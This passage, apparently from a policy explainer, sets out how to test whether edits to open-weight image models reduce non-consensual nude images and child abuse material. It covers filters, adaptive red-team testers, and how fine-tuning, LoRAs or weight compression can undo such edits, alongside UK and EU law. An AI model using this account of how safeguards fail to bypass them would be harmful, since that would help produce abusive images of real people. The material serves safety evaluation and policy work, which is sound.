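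The paper's subtitle claims that company choices "predictably shape" misuse, but these figures don't establish that. Wan and Mochi have nearly the same record of reported safeguards but opposite patterns of use. Cosmos, the only family of the ten whose developer described post-training safeguards in any detail, was almost absent from the sexual forums on Reddit, but so was Mochi. LTX-Video looks heavily misused by one measure and hardly misused by the other two. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that developers disclosed too little for them to analyse directly how safeguards relate to harm. None of the ten developers reported testing its model against further training.

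Sexual content is also only a proxy for abuse, because much of it may show invented people or consenting adults. A popular model attracts more tools, tutorials and LoRAs, which make it more useful for every purpose. Wan accounted for 94% of sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of other videos, so its dominance on that site has little to do with sexual content in particular.

A before-and-after comparison would have a similar problem, because other things changed at the same time. Flux.1 was released as LoRA training was becoming cheaper and easier, and Civitai's ban came alongside new regulation. If misuse of a model fell after a developer edited it, the edit might be the cause, but users might instead have moved to a rival model, or a platform might have started removing the worst material.

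There is not even a basic count of the harmful images made with open-weight models. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that developers can no longer observe how people use a model they have downloaded, and that people who share generated images rarely say how they made them. A watermark could identify the model, and the code for FLUX.2 [dev] includes an example, but a private user can leave out both the watermark and the filters.

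Black Forest Labs says that it monitors misuse of its models and sends takedown requests, but its February announcement gives no figures for misuse after release. The public numbers on Hugging Face are a poor substitute. The page for FLUX.2 [dev] has shown 223,253 downloads in a month, 19 fine-tuned versions and 16 adapters such as LoRAs. Hawkins and colleagues found far more variants of Flux.1 on the same platform, about 3,000. The edit may have discouraged people from adapting FLUX.2 for sexual pictures. It is equally possible that the model's size discouraged them, since it is hard to run even on an expensive graphics card, or that they had no need to adapt a model that can copy a face from one photograph.

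## What tests would establish that an edit makes a system safer?

A developer could fill many of the gaps in this evidence by planning the tests before making the edit. Suppose a small company runs a photo-editing app built on an open-weight model. The company has edited the model to suppress nudity, to stop users from undressing people in uploaded photographs. The app also has a filter that checks finished pictures. The company wants to know whether the edit makes anyone safer.

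### Name the harm and the user

The company wants to prevent someone with no technical skill from making a realistic nude picture of a person who hasn't agreed to it. The tests therefore need uploaded photographs as well as typed requests. The main result should be the number of such pictures the app gives to users, since an overall drop in nudity is easy to measure but doesn't measure this harm directly. If the company also publishes the edited weights, it needs a second set of tests of what people can make after downloading them.

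The legal definition can be narrower than the harm. The EU's ban on undressing tools, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers realistic pictures of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that show neither. In more than half the cases of abuse that Fontana and colleagues found on Grok, users asked for a sexualised outfit. Many of the resulting pictures would probably fall outside the ban, so a company that tested only for banned pictures would miss them.

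The company should also decide in advance what result would make it reject the edit. Otherwise it will be tempted to report whichever detector or set of prompts makes the edit look best.

### Test the edit and the filter together

The company should send the same requests, with the same starting noise, to the unedited and edited models, then run the filter on both sets of pictures. This lets it compare the results with no protection, with the edit alone, with the filter alone and with both.

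Suppose the unedited model produces 1,000 violating pictures, of which the filter would miss 50, and the edited model produces 100 for the same requests. If the edit and the filter fail independently, 5 pictures get past both (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). But if the edit removes only pictures that the filter would have caught, all 50 still get through.

| What happens to the 1,000 pictures | Independent failures | Edit removes only what the filter would catch |
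|---|---|---|
| Edit removes, filter would have caught | 855 | 900 |
| Edit removes, filter would have missed | 45 | 0 |
| Edit leaves, filter catches | 95 | 50 |
| Edit leaves, filter misses | 5 | 50 |

In the last column, the edit removes 90% of violations when tested alone but makes no difference in the app. This could happen if the developer used the same nudity detector to tune the edit and to build the filter.

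The combination could even be worse than the filter alone. If the filter detected none of the edited model's 100 remaining violations, all 100 would get through.

If someone downloads the weights and leaves out the filter, the relevant comparison is between the edited and unedited models, both without the filter, so the edit's full 90% effect counts for as long as the edit lasts.

### Hold usefulness equal

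A model that returned a grey square every time would pass all these tests, so the comparison also has to account for usefulness. Most edits have a strength setting, so the company can adjust the candidates until they are equally useful and then compare their violations.

Suppose edit A lets 1% of harmful requests succeed and completes 70% of harmless ones, while edit B lets 3% of harmful requests succeed and completes 90% of harmless ones. Neither is clearly better. If weakening A raises its completion rate for harmless requests to 90% but lets 6% of harmful ones succeed, B is the better choice at that level of usefulness.

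The harmless requests should include some that resemble the harmful ones. The EU regulation gives useful examples of lawful uses, such as trying on clothes virtually, simulating anatomy for medical purposes and making artistic nudes that show nobody identifiable. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses, and an edit must not block them either.

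### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the company sends the edited model 3,800 harmful requests, about as many prompts as Cinder used to test FLUX.2, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁸⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3800}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/3800}\approx0.00079$$

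The true rate could be as high as about 0.08%, or 790 violations per million similar requests. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. To lower it to ten per million, the company would need about 300,000 requests with no violations.

At a rate of 0.079%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit also depends on how varied the requests are. If the 3,800 requests were ten rewordings of each of 380 ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the company would in effect have run 380 tests, and the upper limit would be about 0.8%.

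### Use testers who adapt

The company needs both a fixed list of requests and testers (people or language-model agents) who learn from each failure and try something else. The testers should spend the same number of hours on the unedited and edited models, with and without the filter.

Because these testers look for weak spots, their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would succeed. The time they need to find the first working attack is more informative. An edit that raised this time from two minutes to three hours might stop a teenager acting on impulse, but probably not the operator of an undressing site.

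The people who run the final test shouldn't be the ones whose early attacks guided the edit. The same people did both in the FLUX.2 evaluation, which was a weakness. A company that can't afford a second team should at least keep some attacks secret from the engineers until they have finished the edit.

### Have people check the detector

With thousands of pictures to judge, the company will probably use an automatic detector. Let s be the share of violating pictures that it flags, f the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake, and q the share of all pictures that it flags. The true rate of violations is then

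$$r=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of violating pictures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags 17.6% of the unedited model's pictures and 2.8% of the edited model's, so the edit appears to have removed 84% of the violations. Correcting for the detector's errors gives violation rates of 20% and about 1%, which means the edit removed about 95%.

But an edit can also change how violations look. If the detector recognised only 20% of the edited model's violations, the same 2.8% would mean a true rate of about 4.4%. So people need to check random samples of flagged and unflagged pictures from each model, without knowing which model made them.

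### Repeat the tests after ordinary changes

If the company publishes the weights, other people will adapt them, often with LoRAs. Even a small developer can afford to train a LoRA on lawful pictures as part of its tests.

The company should give the edited and unedited models the same harmless fine-tuning and compare them again. Without the unedited model, it couldn't tell whether unsafe pictures returned because the edit had failed or because the new training made any model less safe. It should repeat the training several times, since one run could be unusually good or bad. It should separately test whether someone can deliberately restore the edited model's ability to produce nudity.

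Compression can also undo part of an edit. Many people round a model's weights so that it fits on a cheaper graphics card. Suppose an edit changes one weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values become 0.5, so the edit to that weight is lost. Whether the concept returns depends on what happens to all the weights together, so the company should test the compressed versions people are likely to use.

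### Measure misuse after release

The company could give the edited model to a random half of the app's users for a month and keep the rest on the current model, with the filter on for both halves. A news story or a new rival would affect both halves alike, so comparing them would show the edit's effect on misuse within the app. The company should stop the test early if one model is clearly more dangerous.

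Reviewing random pictures may not be enough. If 100 pictures in a million are abusive, a reviewer would have to look at 10,000 to expect to find one. The company would also need to count complaints and the filter's alerts, using the same method for both halves.

Published weights leave no such record. Hotlines can sometimes tell from a picture's metadata which model and LoRA made it. But people can often remove this information completely, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models for making child abuse images. If investigators recorded the base model of each, they could check whether edited models are less common among offenders than among users in general.

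Comparing the amount of AI-generated child abuse material found before and after an edited model's release would be misleading because the total is rising so fast. The IWF identified 13 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. A better test would compare how much is made with edited and unedited models of similar quality over the same months. It would also track the total across all models, in case offenders switched to other models.

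### Testing an edited classifier

For a classifier, the harm might be a missed diagnosis, and the comparison should include the unedited classifier, the edited one and one with a retrained last layer. The engineer then measures accuracy for each group of patients. Suppose the edited classifier is right for about 85% of 50 patients in one group. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

$$0.85\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{50}}\approx0.85\pm0.10$$

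The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Halving the uncertainty would take about 200 patients.

Testing the original and edited classifiers on the same patients gives a more precise comparison. Suppose the edit corrects eight of the 50 answers and makes two correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but this gain could still be chance, because a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time if corrections and new errors were equally likely.

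Choosing the group with the lowest measured accuracy can also make an ineffective edit look useful. If a classifier's true accuracy is 85% in each of 20 groups, and it is tested on 50 patients from each, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 75% by chance alone. If an engineer then edited the classifier to help that group and tested it on new patients from the group, accuracy would probably return to about 85% even if the edit had done nothing. Testing the unedited classifier on the same new patients would show that the edit hadn't caused the improvement.

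The final test should use groups and hospitals that played no part in choosing the edit. Thousands of X-rays from one hospital still come from one set of scanners and one local population, so results from several hospitals are much better evidence. If the edit had no real effect and each hospital were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, all five hospitals in a five-hospital test would show a gain only about 3% of the time.

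Engineers should also list every case that the unedited classifier got right and the edited one got wrong, then check whether those cases have something in common, such as a scanner or a treatment. Otherwise, a rise in average accuracy could hide a new shortcut.

These tests may need sensitive data, such as a patient's race, and privacy law restricts the use of that data. The EU regulation gives more developers and users of AI systems a legal basis for processing it, where strictly necessary, to find and correct bias.

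### What testers may not lawfully generate

UK law makes it hard to test whether a system can produce some of the worst images. It is illegal to make or possess child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, so testers could commit an offence by accidentally producing one, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law blocks companies from testing for such material or exposes them to significant legal risk, so developers can't check whether their safeguards work. The memorandum also applies this to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

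The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. The defence can cover offences involving all three kinds of material. Testers would have to be investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or could be used to produce it. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees.

The authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The IWF has offered to test models before and after release. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports plans for a group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

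Ministers have had this power since June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until they make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester. It is unclear whether they have done either. A separate offence of making or possessing an image generator adapted for child abuse had not come into force by late August. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers.

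The testing power does not itself require developers to have their models tested. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

The law differs elsewhere. According to the IWF's report, US prosecutors can use child abuse laws against someone who produces an AI-generated abuse image of a real child, and obscenity laws if the image is entirely generated. The EU's new ban allows attack tests (red-teaming) where national law provides a defence, so whether these tests are legal depends on the country.

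Testers without authorisation have to use proxies. They can check separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it draws clothed children. The IWF warns that a model that does both may be able to combine them.

Another proxy is a harmless combination of concepts. Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses to study whether removing children from the training data would prevent abuse images. A developer could erase the same combination from a copy of its model and let testers try to bring it back. This would test the editing method, but not the edit in the released model, which targets different content. A proxy can therefore reveal a weakness in the method, but if testers fail to bring the combination back, that is only indirect evidence about the illegal images.

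An authorised tester could check the released model directly. The tester could tell the developer which kinds of request had succeeded and how often, without handing over the pictures, to limit the spread of illegal material.

### What the EU ban requires

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child abuse material, or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers a developer, or "provider", if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (law quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An organisation that uses someone else's system, a "deployer", breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

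The regulation's list of possible safeguards includes changes to the model itself, such as data cleaning and refusal training, along with filters and ways of detecting abuse. Concept erasure isn't on the list, but the list only gives examples, so erasure could qualify.

A developer would still have to show that the edit works. The European Union's regulation calls for safeguards that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material. The safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The explanatory text gives no acceptable rate, so a developer can't tell from it whether 790 violations per million requests would be low enough.

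That text also doesn't define a "significant" modification. Regulators might count retraining the model as significant, but not leaving a filter out of downloaded software. In that case, an edit to the weights could help an open-weight developer more than a filter would. But retraining can take only a few minutes, so regulators could also decide that it isn't significant. A developer that has measured how much training brings the concept back would at least have evidence to support its case.

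After release, developers must also correct misuse they observe or others report. For open-weight models, the regulation accounts for how the developer distributed them, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop undressing apps from spreading through their services.

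The Commission published draft guidelines with the announcement and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027. The announcement says the guidelines explain how the bans apply, but it doesn't say whether they discuss changes to the model itself. The guidelines would be a good place to state whether an edit counts as a safeguard and what evidence a developer needs to show that it works.

### Can small developers afford this?

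The basic comparison takes fairly little computing and labor. Sending 3,800 requests to two models produces 7,600 pictures, and the filter can run on the same pictures. Generating them takes about 11 hours on one graphics card at five seconds each, and one person can review them all in about 32 hours at 15 seconds each. A developer can start with 100 requests and stop if the edit fails often, because showing that an edit is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good.

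Other parts of the plan cost much more. Skilled testers need days or weeks, authorised testing in the UK may carry fees, and a small maker of medical software may struggle to get X-rays from five hospitals. A company of five people faces much the same costs as one of 5,000, so requiring the full plan from everyone could leave only the largest firms in the market.

The EU rules make some allowance for this. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, and small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits on fines instead of the higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum is €140,000. But a model's potential for harm depends on its abilities and how many people use it, not on the size of the company that made it, and a five-person company can publish a model that millions download.

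Testing requirements would be fairer if they depended on the harm and the number of likely users. A company that adapts a large developer's model could rely on that developer's published tests and repeat only those that its own changes might affect. This would work only if large developers published their prompts, error rates and results after further training. A company that can't afford the testing needed to publish a model's weights could keep the model on its own servers, where it can still correct an edit that fails.
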